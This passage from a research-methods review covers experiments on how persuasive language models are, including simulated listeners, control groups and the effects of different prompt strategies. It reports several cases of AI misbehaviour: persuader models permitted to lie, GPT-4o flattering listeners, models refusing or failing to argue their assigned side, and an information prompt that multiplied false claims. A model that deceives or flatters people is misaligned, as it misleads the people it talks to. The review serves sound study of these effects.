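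A much larger replication found a drawback. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, ran six classic political science experiments on each of three samples of American adults, 13,163 people in all. Every participant took part in all six, answering the outcome question once in two experiments chosen at random and twice in the other four. In three of the experiments, the second question used a different wording, such as "welfare" instead of "assistance to the poor". The other three gave people information, party cues or a one-sided message between two identical questions, which is closer to a persuasion experiment.

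Effects were smaller with repeated questions in 16 of the 18 comparisons, and by 20% on average (95% confidence interval 11.5 to 28.5%). This fits a wish to be consistent better than a wish to please the experimenter, which should have made the effects larger if it had been the main problem. Jordan and colleagues could not establish the cause. In the experiment most like arguing both sides, people received a message for or against genetically modified organisms, and the effect was 10 to 20% smaller with repeated questions, depending on the sample.

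In exchange, standard errors fell by a median of 49%. That figure includes the question-wording experiments, where everyone answered both versions and the gains were largest. In the three experiments that gave each person one message, the median reduction was 41%, about what nearly tripling the sample would achieve.

Whether the gain in precision outweighs the bias depends on the size of the experiment. Let *τ* be the true effect and *s* the standard error without a first question. Mean squared error, which adds the squared bias to the squared standard error, is *s*² without the first question. With it, assuming a 21% shrinkage (the average for these three experiments) and a 41% smaller standard error, it is (0.21*τ*)² + (0.59*s*)². The first question therefore gives a more accurate estimate when *τ* is below about 3.8*s*. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points and each group has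 500 people, the first question improves accuracy for effects below about 6 points. With 5,000 people per group, it does so only for effects below about 2 points, and for larger effects the bias outweighs the gain in precision.

A proportional loss does little harm when comparing strategies. Effects of 10 and 6 points would shrink to about 8 and 5, in the same order. It would be a bigger problem if recording their views just before the argument made opponents harder to persuade than supporters. The experiments on foreign aid and methadone clinics can't show whether this happens in conversations with a language model. A researcher who already has everyone's screening answers can test this by repeating the question just before the argument for a random half of the participants.

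Adding material between the two questions to make people forget their first answer doesn't seem worthwhile. Jordan and colleagues varied the amount of material and found that more of it made the effects very slightly smaller. The type of panel also made little difference, even though the typical member of one panel had taken two surveys in the past month and the typical member of another had taken at least 30. A later version of the work, *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research*, still largely recommends asking the question twice.

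Asking people afterwards whether they changed their minds is no substitute for comparing their answers from before and after. In the same replication, only 39% of the people whose answers changed reported the change correctly. Half said their view had stayed about the same, and 11% reported a change in the opposite direction.

### Letting one listener hear both sides

A study can also have each person hear the case for a proposition and then the case against it, with half of them hearing the two in reverse order, so that each listener serves as their own comparison. Liu and Zhang (2026) show in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* that averaging over both periods of this design gives *τ* + *δ*/2, where *τ* is the true difference between the two treatments and *δ* is the difference between the two orders in how much the first treatment carries over into the second answer. The average is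 correct only if *δ* is zero, meaning that the average carryover is the same in both orders.

Having each listener hear both arguments in turn, then averaging the two periods, assumes that the first argument's effect doesn't last. That is a strange assumption about persuasion, though it may be reasonable for question wordings. Suppose the case for a proposition raises agreement by 4 points, the case against lowers it by 4, and both effects last. If two groups hear the arguments in opposite orders, they differ by 8 points after the first argument, which is the true difference. After the second, both groups have heard both arguments and don't differ at all. The average of the two periods is 4 points, half the true difference, and the error grows as the effects become more durable.

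Researchers often run a statistical test for carryover and average the periods if the test finds nothing. Liu and Zhang show that this is unsafe, because under mild conditions the carryover test is weaker than the test for the treatment effect. When they added an artificial carryover of 0.20 points to real data on a three-point scale, the carryover test did not detect it. They support designs of this kind where researchers can justify equal carryover in advance and report how large a difference in carryover would overturn the result. In a persuasion experiment, it is safer for each person to hear only one side of any given topic, though they can take part on several unrelated topics.

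### Asking after every message

Asking people for their views only before and after a conversation shows how far those views moved but not when. For *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) built PersuasionTrace, a web platform where participants rate their agreement on a 0–100 scale before the conversation, after each of the persuader's messages and once more at the end. The persuader, OpenAI's GPT-5, was told to argue only for its assigned position, not to hedge, and to keep each message under 300 characters, and it was allowed to lie. Each participant had one conversation, which usually lasted four turns and had a ten-minute limit.

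| Group | People | What they discussed |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 9 | An unrelated subject, such as whether dogs are better than cats |
| Standard | 32 | A set proposition, in text |
| Personal | 106 | A decision in their own life, over 2 to 10 turns |
| Audio | 24 | A set proposition, in speech with a transcript |
| Related beliefs | 84 | "Social media are making people stupid", with extra questions about connected beliefs |

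The standard, personal and audio groups all moved significantly further towards the model's side than the control group. But the control group had only nine people, and Moore and colleagues collected data from some of the groups at different times, so comparisons between groups should be treated with caution.

An algorithm sorted the 84 people who discussed social media into two clusters by how their answers changed during the conversation. On average, the 44 people in the first cluster ended about 4 points closer to the model's side, and the 40 in the second ended about 44 points closer. The second group made most of that movement early in the conversation, then drifted part of the way back and settled. Measuring belief only after the first message or two would have overstated how far these people ended up moving.

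The two clusters don't show that there are two kinds of people, because Moore and colleagues set the algorithm to find two, and it would have split a smooth range of responses in two as well. They say that overall movement largely drives the split. The people who moved further also tended to start with higher agreement. Since GPT-5 argued against whichever side the listener favoured, most of this group heard the case against the proposition, and someone who starts at 95 can drop further than someone who starts at 55. Interpreting the early jump and the drift back also requires a control group that answers the same question just as often, because some of both could be noise.

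Answering the same question six times in ten minutes may itself change the answers. Moore and colleagues warn that it could encourage people to settle on a number. An experimenter can check for this by giving the repeated questions to only a random half of the participants and comparing the two halves' final answers. Without that check, it is better to ask after every turn only when the study is about how views change during the conversation.

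### Language models as listeners

Recruiting hundreds of people for each strategy is slow and expensive, so researchers often use a language model to simulate the listener. Language models also judge debates, but simulating a listener is harder because the model has to reproduce a particular person's view and change it when that person would.

On ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and award a "delta" to a reply that changes their view. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, took 3,016 replies that had earned a delta directly and paired each with a reply to the same post that had not. They told eight language models to play the person who wrote the post and judge, one reply at a time, whether the reply had changed their view.

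Chen and colleagues scored the models with Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases in which model and human agree, and *p*ₑ is the share in which they would agree by chance, given how often each says yes. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Half of the replies had earned a delta, so *p*ₑ is 0.5 however often a model says yes, and kappa equals 2*p*ₒ − 1. The models scored between 0.079 (GPT-4o-mini) and 0.178 (GPT-5.5), so they agreed with the human in about 54 to 59% of cases.

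Some of the errors come from the labels, since an author may have changed their mind without awarding a delta, or only after further discussion. The models also had no information about the author beyond the post, and a person would struggle to guess which reply persuaded a stranger too. But noisy labels can't explain how much the models differed. The error rates that Chen and colleagues report imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered that it was persuaded by about 80% of the replies and GLM-4.7 by about 32%, although the two were about equally accurate. When Gemini was prompted to predict the author's reaction as an outside observer, the figure fell to about 20%. A researcher could therefore make the same arguments look very persuasive or very weak by choosing a different model or rewording the prompt.

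The models also differed from people in which replies persuaded them. Replies that brought in new material did better with people, while replies that stayed close to the wording of the original post did better with the models. Purely emotional appeals succeeded with 42% of people and 24% of models, though there were only about 60 such replies. Replies that combined emotion with appeals to credibility did better with the models (49%) than with people (43%). Differences like these would distort a comparison of strategies even if the average persuasion rate were right. Adding more models wouldn't fix this, because agreement among the models was considerably higher than their agreement with people.

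### Simulating one person at a time

The experiment by Pohl and colleagues gave the models much more information. Its 391 participants rated their view of universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs on a five-point scale, read three Reddit comments on each topic and rated their view again. Six language models then simulated each participant. Each model received the person's demographic details, personality scores, familiarity with the topic and starting view, along with the same comments.

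| Model | Average human answer minus simulated answer | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.02 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.06 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.06 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.12 | 0.90 |

Only Llama's answers leaned significantly in one direction. But a model can have no average bias and still be inaccurate, for example if it is two steps too high for one person and two steps too low for another. GPT-5 Mini had the smallest bias and nearly the largest errors. Errors in opposite directions on different topics also offset each other in the average. Since many people didn't change their answer at all, a fair baseline for any simulator is a rule that predicts no change for anybody.

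The models changed their views more often than people did, but in smaller steps, and mostly gave too few extreme answers. Their rankings of the three comments by convincingness were unrelated to those of the people they were simulating, with rank correlations between −0.04 and 0.02, where 1 would mean the same order. The wording of the statement also affected some models more than people. Simulated support from Gemini 3 Flash fell by 0.54 points after the comments when the statement favoured a universal basic income, but by only 0.05 when it opposed one. Among the human participants, the falls were 0.43 and 0.36. In a matched stance design, an error like this could look like a real difference between the two sides.

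When the models had to infer a person's starting view from demographics, personality and familiarity with the topic, all six got the distribution of starting views wrong, and their later answers differed significantly from the human ones. Removing the demographic and personality details while keeping the real starting view made no consistent difference. Researchers who build simulated audiences from ages, occupations and personality scores are therefore leaving out the information that mattered most here.

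### A listener with explicit beliefs

Moore and colleagues tried to improve on ordinary simulated listeners by giving theirs a Bayesian network, a set of beliefs connected by probabilities. A person who believes that short videos shorten attention spans, for instance, is more likely to believe that social media are making people stupid. At each turn, a language model splits the persuader's message into points and estimates which beliefs each one affects, in which direction and how strongly. The program then adjusts the probabilities, and the language model writes a reply that fits them.

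When a point supports the persuader's goal, the program multiplies the odds of the belief by 1 + *fu*. Here *f* combines the point's relevance and rhetorical force, and *u* is how clearly it supports the goal. With *f* at 0.5 and *u* at 0.8, the factor is 1.4, so a belief at 50% would rise to about 58%. The language model still interprets the arguments, but it can no longer change the belief arbitrarily.

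Moore and colleagues compared this listener with an ordinary language model and with one that had the network in its prompt but did not have to update it by the rule. In one test, they replaced GPT-5 with a naive persuader that only repeated that the proposition was true or that it was false. They also entered this persuader in a contest with five recent language models.

| Simulated listener | Human-likeness (0–100) | Gap between arguing for and against | Extra movement from naive persuader | Naive persuader's rank out of six |
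|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 81.3 | 7.7 points | −6.9 points | 6th |
| Ordinary model | 64.7 | 15.4 points | +7.6 points | 2nd |
| Model with network in prompt | 64.2 | 23.6 points | +9.8 points | 1st |

The results are strong evidence against using ordinary simulated listeners, which changed their views more when the persuader merely repeated itself than when GPT-5 argued with them. In a discussion of whether felons should regain the right to vote, one listener went from 1% to 93% agreement when GPT-5 argued for the proposition, but when it started at 99% and GPT-5 argued against, it didn't move.

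The evidence that the Bayesian listener resembles people is weaker. Its human-likeness score matches the 80.0 that real conversations received, but the judge was another language model, GPT-5.4, so the score measures how human the listener seems to that model. A small gap between the two sides doesn't prove realism either, since people may find one side of a topic more convincing. The most direct test compared each simulator's final beliefs and changes in belief with those of real people who started with similar views. The Bayesian listener had an average error of 0.143 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the other two simulators had errors of 0.145. Moore and colleagues treat this as a pilot result, and it covers only one proposition.

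### Using simulated listeners for pilots

Simulated listeners are useful for testing the setup before the real experiment starts, even if they don't change their minds the way people do. Trial runs with them can show whether a persuader stops arguing its assigned side by the third turn, refuses to argue one side of a topic or runs past the time limit. Researchers can test all four conditions this way in an afternoon. The runs also produce practice data for checking that the software saves every answer and that the analysis recovers an effect the researcher has deliberately included.

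A researcher might use a simulator to estimate how far people will move, or to claim that one strategy beats another, that opponents are harder to persuade than supporters or that a change will last. To support any of these, the researcher would need to show that the simulator reproduces human results for the same strategies on both sides of similar topics. A correct overall average isn't enough. If evidence moves people by 4 points and stories move them by 6, a simulator that predicts 7 and 3 gets the average right but ranks the two strategies in the wrong order.

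The same problem arises when researchers use simulated listeners to narrow down a list of strategies. If they try twenty on a language model and test only the best three on people, a strategy that works on people but not on models is never tested on people. Going by the Reddit comparison, emotional appeals would be among the strategies most likely to be dropped. It is safer to use the simulation to find and fix faulty prompts, and to choose the strategies on other grounds.

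## Assigning sides and adding control groups

After listeners give their first answers, the experimenter decides which side of the topic each will hear. The model can argue the same side to everyone, argue against each listener's view, or argue a side chosen at random. This assignment rule determines which effects the study can estimate and which errors a control group has to remove.

### Three rules for assigning sides

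The simplest rule is to argue the same side of a topic to every listener. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used this rule to compare language models with human persuaders, including world-champion debaters. Listeners rated their agreement with one of ten stances on UK policy, then talked with a model or a person who argued for that stance. With a control group, this rule gives the average effect of arguing one side to the whole audience, which a campaign promoting that side needs to know.

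Assigning a fixed side gives no information about how persuasive arguments for the opposite side would be. The debaters in this study had voted for the stances they expected to argue most persuasively, so the opposite stances might have been harder to defend. The study also can't separate the effect of alignment from the effects of other differences between the camps.

In other studies, the model always argues the side the listener rejects. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) studied conversations that reduce belief in conspiracy theories. Participants described a theory they found convincing, a model restated it as a single claim, and participants rated their confidence in that claim from 0 to 100. The analysis included only people who answered 50 or above, and in the standard conversation the model argued against their theory. This design is an efficient way to study people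 who disagree with an argument, because almost every participant does. But without listeners who already agree with the argument, it can't show whether disagreement makes people easier or harder to persuade.

The remaining option is to assign the side at random among people with similar prior beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, participants named a conspiracy theory they were uncertain about, and the researchers randomly assigned the model to argue for or against it. They chose uncertain people because committed believers and committed sceptics differ in many other ways. A matched stance design repeats this random assignment among firm opponents, firm supporters and everyone in between. Some people in each group hear each side, so the experimenter can compare aligned and misaligned arguments within the same group.

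### Drawing the side and the strategy together

The procedure below is for an experiment with three strategies.

1. At the start of the session, ask each listener to rate the proposition from 0 to 100, and place them in one of five bands: 0–22, 23–44, 45–55 (the neutral band), 56–77 or 78–100.
2. For each band of each topic, write a list of eight places. Six are the combinations of two sides and three strategies, and two are for the control group. Shuffle the list.
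3. Give each new listener the next place on their band's list. When the list runs out, shuffle a new one.
4. Label one of the two control places "for" and the other "against". Control listeners hear neither side, but the label lets the experimenter score their answers as if they had.
5. Save the assignment before the conversation starts, and never change it, even if the listener leaves or the model fails to argue its side.
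6. Ask everyone the same question again at the end.

Each complete list includes every strategy once on each side within the band, so no strategy can end up with a friendlier audience by luck. If a topic has few participants, many lists will stay unfinished, so three wider bands are better.

### How regression to the mean affects each rule

Suppose a population averages 55 on the agreement scale, with 40% of people answering 25 and 60% answering 75. The retest reliability is 0.8, meaning that answers on two occasions correlate at 0.8, and the spread of answers stays the same. If nobody hears an argument, the expected second answer is the average plus 0.8 times the distance of the first answer from it:

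55 + 0.8 × (25 − 55) = 31

55 + 0.8 × (75 − 55) = 71

Opponents drift up by 6 points and supporters drift down by 4. If the model always argues the side the listener rejects, both drifts count as movement toward the argument, giving a false gain of 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 4 = 4.8 points. Always arguing the side the listener favours gives a false loss of the same size.

With random assignment, half of each camp drifts toward the argued side and half drifts away from it, so the errors cancel in the overall average but not in the comparison between misaligned and aligned listeners. Misaligned listeners show a false gain of 4.8 points and aligned listeners a false loss of 4.8, so the difference between them is off by 9.6 points.

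| Assignment rule | False average effect | False gap between misaligned and aligned listeners |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed side | 0 | 10 |
| Always the rejected side | +4.8 | No aligned listeners |
| Always the favoured side | −4.8 | No misaligned listeners |
| Random within bands | 0 | 9.6 |

When the side is fixed, the score that an argument with no effect would get depends on who takes part. If the experimenter recruited equal numbers from the two camps, arguing for the proposition would show a false gain of 1 point. If sides were assigned at random within bands, the false effect would still average out to zero.

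A control group removes these errors if the experimenter scores it in the same way, by camp and toward the side each listener would have heard. Suppose arguments really move misaligned listeners by 8 points and aligned listeners by 4. The raw changes would be 12.8 and −0.8, so the argument would seem to backfire slightly among people who already agree with it. The control group would change by 4.8 and −4.8, and subtracting these gives the correct 8 and 4. Moore and colleagues, who always argued against the listener's first answer, scored their control conversations this way. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a field experiment on universal basic income, also scores answers toward the side argued.

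The real drift can be much smaller than in this example. In the second experiment by Costello and colleagues, belief in the conspiracy theories fell by 14.6 points after the standard conversation and by 1.4 points in a control group that talked with a model about something else. Regression to the mean could therefore explain only about a tenth of the change. The drift was likely small in part because people remember an answer they gave a few minutes earlier.

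The drift may be larger over longer periods. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports no significant drift in its control group after five minutes. Two weeks later, control participants who had started above 5 had moved significantly downward, while people the chatbot had persuaded to lower their ratings kept their new ratings. But these comparisons involve only a few dozen people.

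### What random assignment shows without a control group

Even without a control group, random assignment lets the experimenter compare people in the same camp who hear the case for the proposition with those who hear the case against it. Both groups drift by the same amount, so the drift cancels out of the difference between their final answers. That difference is the effect of the aligned argument plus the effect of the misaligned one, or 12 points in the example above. But the experimenter can't tell whether the two effects are 8 and 4 points or 6 and 6.

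The conspiracy study with uncertain participants had no control group, because earlier experiments had found almost no change in belief among people who chatted about unrelated topics. In its first experiment, belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. Drift that affected both groups equally would not change the total difference of 25.7 points, but it could undermine the conclusion that the two effects were about equally large. If belief would have fallen by 1 point anyway, the effects would be 14.6 and 11.1 points. The gap between them would then be 3.5 points, which would have been statistically significant, rather than 1.5, which was not.

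### What the control group should do

Researchers use several kinds of control group, and each answers a different question.

| Control group | What people do between the two answers | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| No message | Nothing, or an unrelated task | The effect of the whole session, including the time spent thinking about the topic and talking with a model |
| Active | Talk with a model about an unrelated subject | What a persuasive conversation adds to talking with a model |
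| Neutral information | Read about or discuss the topic without anyone taking a side | What taking a side adds to information about the topic |

An active control is usually the best choice for measuring persuasion because it takes as much time and effort as the persuasive conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues had their control group chat with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral, non-political topic. Costello and colleagues randomly assigned each person one of three topics (the American medical system, firefighters, or cats and dogs) so that their results wouldn't depend on a single topic. However, a chat about the medical system might be somewhat related to a theory about vaccines.

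Neutral information is harder to produce than it sounds. The voice experiment on feminism by Frantzi and colleagues shows how much the choice of comparison can matter, because it had two candidates: the conversations in which GPT-4o had no assigned stance, and the control group's recordings of their own views. The recordings account for the effect of thinking about feminism and putting a view into words. The spoken conversations lasted about ten minutes on average. On the 0–10 scale, where higher numbers mean that feminism has gone too far, the results were:

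| Group | People | Average first answer | Average change | Difference from control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model argued "not far enough" | 151 | 4.79 | −1.13 | −0.96 |
| Model had no assigned stance | 164 | 4.60 | −0.54 | −0.37 |
| Model argued "too far" | 137 | 4.90 | +0.18 | +0.38 |
| Control | 164 | 4.57 | −0.22 | – |

The last column takes first answers into account and applies to someone who started at the midpoint, so it differs slightly from simple subtraction.

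The control group also moved toward "not far enough", by 0.22 points. Saying their views aloud may have changed those views, or people may have become more careful about how they sounded. Regression to the mean doesn't explain the shift, because people in the control group who started near either end of the scale stayed about as far from the middle. The case for "not far enough" was about two and a half times as effective as the case for "too far", but it would have seemed six times as effective without a control group.

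Using the conversations without an assigned stance as the baseline would reverse the order of the two effects. Against that baseline, arguing "not far enough" moved people by 0.59 points and arguing "too far" moved them by 0.75. Both comparisons are valid. The one with the control group measures how far each conversation moved people from where they would otherwise have been, and the other measures what the instruction to take a side added to GPT-4o's usual behaviour. Because that behaviour was not neutral, the group without an assigned stance is a poor baseline for measuring persuasion.

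Researchers can also test whether the form of an argument matters by giving a comparison group an opposing argument in another form. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, one group read a written case against their view and could search the web, while another debated GPT-4o, which argued against their view. Views changed by an average of 0.75 points on a five-point scale among the readers and 0.87 among the debaters, a difference that was not statistically significant. Debating GPT-4o therefore added little to the change seen with reading. This small difference doesn't mean that people were hard to persuade, since both groups met opposing arguments. Nor do the averages show that people were persuaded, because they count the size of each change regardless of its direction, so random movements up and down add to the average instead of cancelling out.

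### Answers meant to please the researcher

Participants who guess a study's purpose may give the answers they think the researchers want, which psychologists call a demand effect. An active control, such as a conversation about cats and dogs, doesn't remove this effect, because only the participants who heard arguments for abolishing the death penalty can tell which way their views are supposed to move. Demand can therefore inflate the measured effect for both aligned and misaligned listeners. If it is equally strong for every strategy, it cancels out when the experimenter compares strategies.

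One way to test for demand effects is to tell a random group the study's purpose and see whether their beliefs change more. In their first experiment, Costello and colleagues told 132 people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. Belief fell by 9.1 points in this group and by 10.9 points after the standard conversation, so there is no sign that people were trying to please. However, the comparison could reliably detect only a difference of about six or seven points. The announcement may also have made people wary, which could mask a demand effect. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 participants, found that disclosing persuasive intent reduces persuasion.

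A more informative design would tell a random half of participants that the researchers expect people to be persuaded, and the other half that the researchers expect people to stand firm. Both halves would be equally wary, and any difference between them would show how much people adjust their answers to the researchers' expectations.

Evidence from other experiments is mostly reassuring. According to *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), Mummolo and Peterson (2019) tested more than 12,000 people and found that telling them the hypothesis did not alter treatment effects. Hackenburg and colleagues could still detect the models' effect five to ten months later, when few people would be trying to please a researcher. But it had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, so a wish to please could account for part of the immediate effect. In a separate experiment, they found that people who had talked with a model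 donated more of a £1 bonus to charity than the control group did, even though donating to please the researchers would have cost them money.

Researchers can also check whether the effect is larger among people who tend to give flattering answers about themselves. In *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), a field experiment during the 2024 US elections, 73% of participants said that one of its aims was to study how creators affect political attitudes. The researchers used official turnout records to identify the 28% who said they had voted but had not. The effects on political positions were nearly identical for these people and for those who had reported truthfully.

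Demand effects may be stronger on one side of a topic. Frantzi and colleagues point out that people with anti-feminist views may have felt more comfortable expressing them after talking with a model that argued feminism had gone too far. Their answers would then change even though their beliefs hadn't. Averaging over both sides would halve this error but not remove it.

### People who leave before the end

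Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, but dropout can make them less comparable. Listeners who spend ten minutes hearing that they are wrong have more reason to quit than listeners who hear that they are right. Suppose a misaligned argument moves half of its listeners by 10 points and doesn't move the others, so the average effect is 5 points. If a fifth of the unmoved listeners leave, the average among those who remain is about 5.6 points. A balanced design doesn't cancel this error, because it arises only among listeners who hear misaligned arguments.

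Too few people dropped out of the second experiment by Costello and colleagues to have produced its result. The final answer was missing for 5.1% of people in the standard conversation, 2.4% in the control group and 0.8% of those who got a single message instead of a conversation. When the researchers reran the analysis assuming that none of the 26 missing people had changed their minds, the conversation's effect was still 12.5 points. Even under the harsher assumption that everyone missing from the standard conversation would have ended at 100 and everyone missing from the control group at 0, the effect would still be more than 9 points if these people started near the average.

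The voice experiment lost many more participants. Of the 870 people who passed the first attention check, 254 (29%) are missing from the final sample. The difference in dropout between groups just missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.064), and the "too far" group ended up the smallest. With so many people missing, the lack of a significant difference isn't very reassuring on its own. But fewer than 60 of the missing people had talked with the model, so most can't have left because of its arguments. Frantzi and colleagues suspect technical problems.

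Experimenters can prevent much of this dropout by randomly assigning sides only after people have passed the attention checks and tested their microphones, and by letting anyone end a conversation early and go straight to the final question. They should also report how many people with each prior belief they assigned to each side, and how many in each group finished.

### When the model gives way to the listener

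The listener may also persuade the model. After each debate in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, the researchers gave GPT-4o the transcript and asked it to rate its agreement with the proposition. Its ratings had moved by an average of 1.19 points on the five-point scale, more than the listeners' ratings. The average gap between GPT-4o's rating and the listener's shrank from 3.46 points to 1.71. When GPT-4o had personal information about the listener, its ratings moved by 1.48 points.

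This matters most for comparisons between aligned and misaligned listeners. A model arguing for the listener's side faces little pressure to back down, but one arguing against it may defend its position less firmly as the conversation goes on. Misaligned listeners would then hear a weaker argument, and the experimenter could wrongly conclude that they are harder to persuade.

Something like this may have happened in the voice experiment. GPT-4o usually avoided opponents' reasons when it argued for "too far", but not when it argued for "not far enough". Frantzi and colleagues' estimates imply that the case for "not far enough" would move someone who started at 8 by 1.7 points toward that view, and someone who started at 2 by 0.2 points. The case for "too far" would move someone who started at 2 by about 0.6 points and someone who started at 8 by 0.2, but this difference was not statistically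 significant. An experiment with only the "not far enough" arguments would have suggested that people who disagree move much further than people who agree, while one with only the "too far" arguments would have found no clear difference.

Frantzi and colleagues also compared the two speakers' wording turn by turn. In the later turns of the "too far" conversations, GPT-4o's wording moved closer to the listener's, although these estimates are very uncertain. Flattery doesn't seem to explain the results. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning that it validated listeners excessively and softened its challenges, in about 87% of conversations for each assigned side and in 98% of those without an assigned stance. People who had sycophantic conversations rated them as more persuasive and pleasant, but their opinions didn't change more than other participants' did.

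Sometimes a model argues against the side it was assigned. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies*, GPT-5.2 argued for the conspiracy theory in only 21% of the conversations in which it was told to, and argued against it in 62.5%. Belief in the conspiracy theory fell by 14 points in this group. An experimenter who looked only at the assigned side might conclude that the arguments for the theory had backfired, even though most participants never heard them.

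The main analysis should keep everyone on their assigned side, even when the model failed to argue that side. A model may fail more often with certain topics or listeners, so dropping the failed conversations could make the remaining groups no longer comparable. A second analysis can then estimate how much the failures mattered. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate information, the case for the theories raised belief by 4.6 points and the case against them lowered it by 11.0, a gap of 6.4 points. GPT-4o had failed to argue for the theory in 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to. The researchers therefore compared the conversations in which it did argue for the theory with those conversations against a theory in which it would also have been willing to argue for it. The gap shrank to 3.1 points, so about half of it seems to have come from GPT-4o's failure to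 argue its assigned side.

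## Comparing strategies while the argued side stays the same

To test whether evidence persuades better than storytelling, a researcher gives the model one of two prompts at random and compares people who read arguments for the same side of the same topic. Random assignment makes the two groups of readers similar, but the texts may differ in more than strategy. A model told to cite evidence may also write more, make more claims and get more of them wrong.

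The comparison measures the effect of the whole prompt, including anything it changed besides the strategy. Before attributing a difference in persuasion to the strategy, researchers have to read what the model wrote. If one prompt asks for stories, a reader who hasn't seen the prompts should be able to tell which texts it produced. Researchers can find other differences between the texts with the same checks of length, claims and accuracy that they use to compare the two sides of a topic.

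### Eight prompts and the advantage of information

In their experiments on British political issues, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the model one of eight prompts at random in each conversation. The basic prompt was only "Be as persuasive as you can". Others were instructions to use facts and evidence, storytelling, moral reframing (arguing from the listener's own moral values) or deep canvassing, a campaign technique of asking people about their experiences and listening without judgement. The listeners included aligned and misaligned people.

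The information prompt was the most persuasive, moving people by 10.60 points compared with 8.34 for the basic prompt. Averaged across the experiments, its advantage over the basic prompt was 2.29 points (95% confidence interval 1.84 to 2.75), while the next-best prompt's was 1.37. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did significantly worse than the basic prompt, so telling a model to use a technique from the persuasion literature can make it less persuasive.

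The information prompt also produced the most checkable claims. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 per conversation with this prompt and fewer than 10 with the others. Among the most persuasive models, it also lowered the share of claims that were accurate:

| Model | Accurate claims, information prompt | Accurate claims, other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 62% | 78% |
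| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

With the prompt, GPT-4o's 25 claims at 62% accuracy would include about 15 accurate and 10 inaccurate ones, compared with about 8 and 2 for 10 claims at 78% accuracy. The prompt roughly doubled the number of true claims listeners heard and more than quadrupled the number of false ones.

The errors were probably a by-product. As described earlier, telling a model to fabricate information didn't make it significantly more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues also fine-tuned open models on persuasive conversations, which raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 percentage points and left persuasiveness about the same.

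The number of claims seems to matter more, and in the researchers' analysis it accounts for 44% of the variation in persuasive effects across all their conditions. But it can't be the whole explanation. In another test, they trained a model to predict how far a reply would move the listener, then had the persuader generate at least 12 replies at each turn and send the one predicted to move the listener most. This made open models 2.32 points more persuasive, though they made only 1.15 more claims per conversation. At the researchers' estimate of 0.30 points per claim across prompts, the extra claims would account for about 0.35 points.

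A researcher could test the effect of the number of claims directly by randomly telling the model to make either five or fifteen claims within the same word limit. Length can also be an experimental condition. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues limited a model to human speed and length in part of their comparison with expert persuaders. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) examines the detail of a model's answers and the confidence it expresses. Detailed answers with medium confidence were associated with the largest overall changes in belief, while very confident answers led to fewer reversals of stance.

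### The same prompt with newer models

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, used the same information prompt and did not find an overall advantage for it. They ran two experiments with American participants, mainly to compare newer models with each other and with campaign advertising. The experiments covered two proposals: raising the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour, and letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition. In the first experiment, the models increased support for the tuition proposal by 20.3 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video.

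In the first experiment, with 12,988 participants, the models argued one fixed side of each issue, for the tuition proposal and against the higher minimum wage, so some listeners were aligned and others misaligned. In the second, with 6,157 participants, the models always argued against the listener's first answer, so everyone was misaligned. The table gives the effect of each prompt compared with a placebo group, in percentage points. Answers were divided into support and everything else, and a percentage point means one more person in a hundred on the argued side of that divide, not a point on an agreement scale.

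| Model | Experiment | Plain prompt | Information prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | First | 18.5 | 19.2 | +0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | First | 16.4 | 18.2 | +1.8 |
| Grok 4 | First | 14.8 | 15.6 | +0.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | First | 17.1 | 12.7 | −4.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Second | 17.4 | 20.3 | +2.9 |
| Gemini 3 | Second | 15.9 | 13.6 | −2.3 |
| Grok 4 | Second | 10.4 | 13.7 | +3.3 |
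| GPT-5 | Second | 20.4 | 11.0 | −9.4 |

Chen, Kalla and Le conclude that the information prompt helps Claude and Grok and hurts GPT. The evidence for the harm to GPT is stronger than the evidence for the help to the others. In the first experiment, the standard error of each difference is at most about 1.7 points, so chance is unlikely to explain GPT-4.1's drop but could easily explain the gains for Claude, Gemini and Grok. Claude and Grok gained in both experiments, though, which is some evidence that the prompt helps them.

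The benchmark's ranking of models also depends on the prompt. Averaged over the two prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first in the second experiment, GPT-5 second and Grok 4 last. But GPT-5 was the most persuasive of the four models with the plain prompt and the least persuasive with the information prompt. Similarly, if a study compares strategies using only one model, their order might be different with another.

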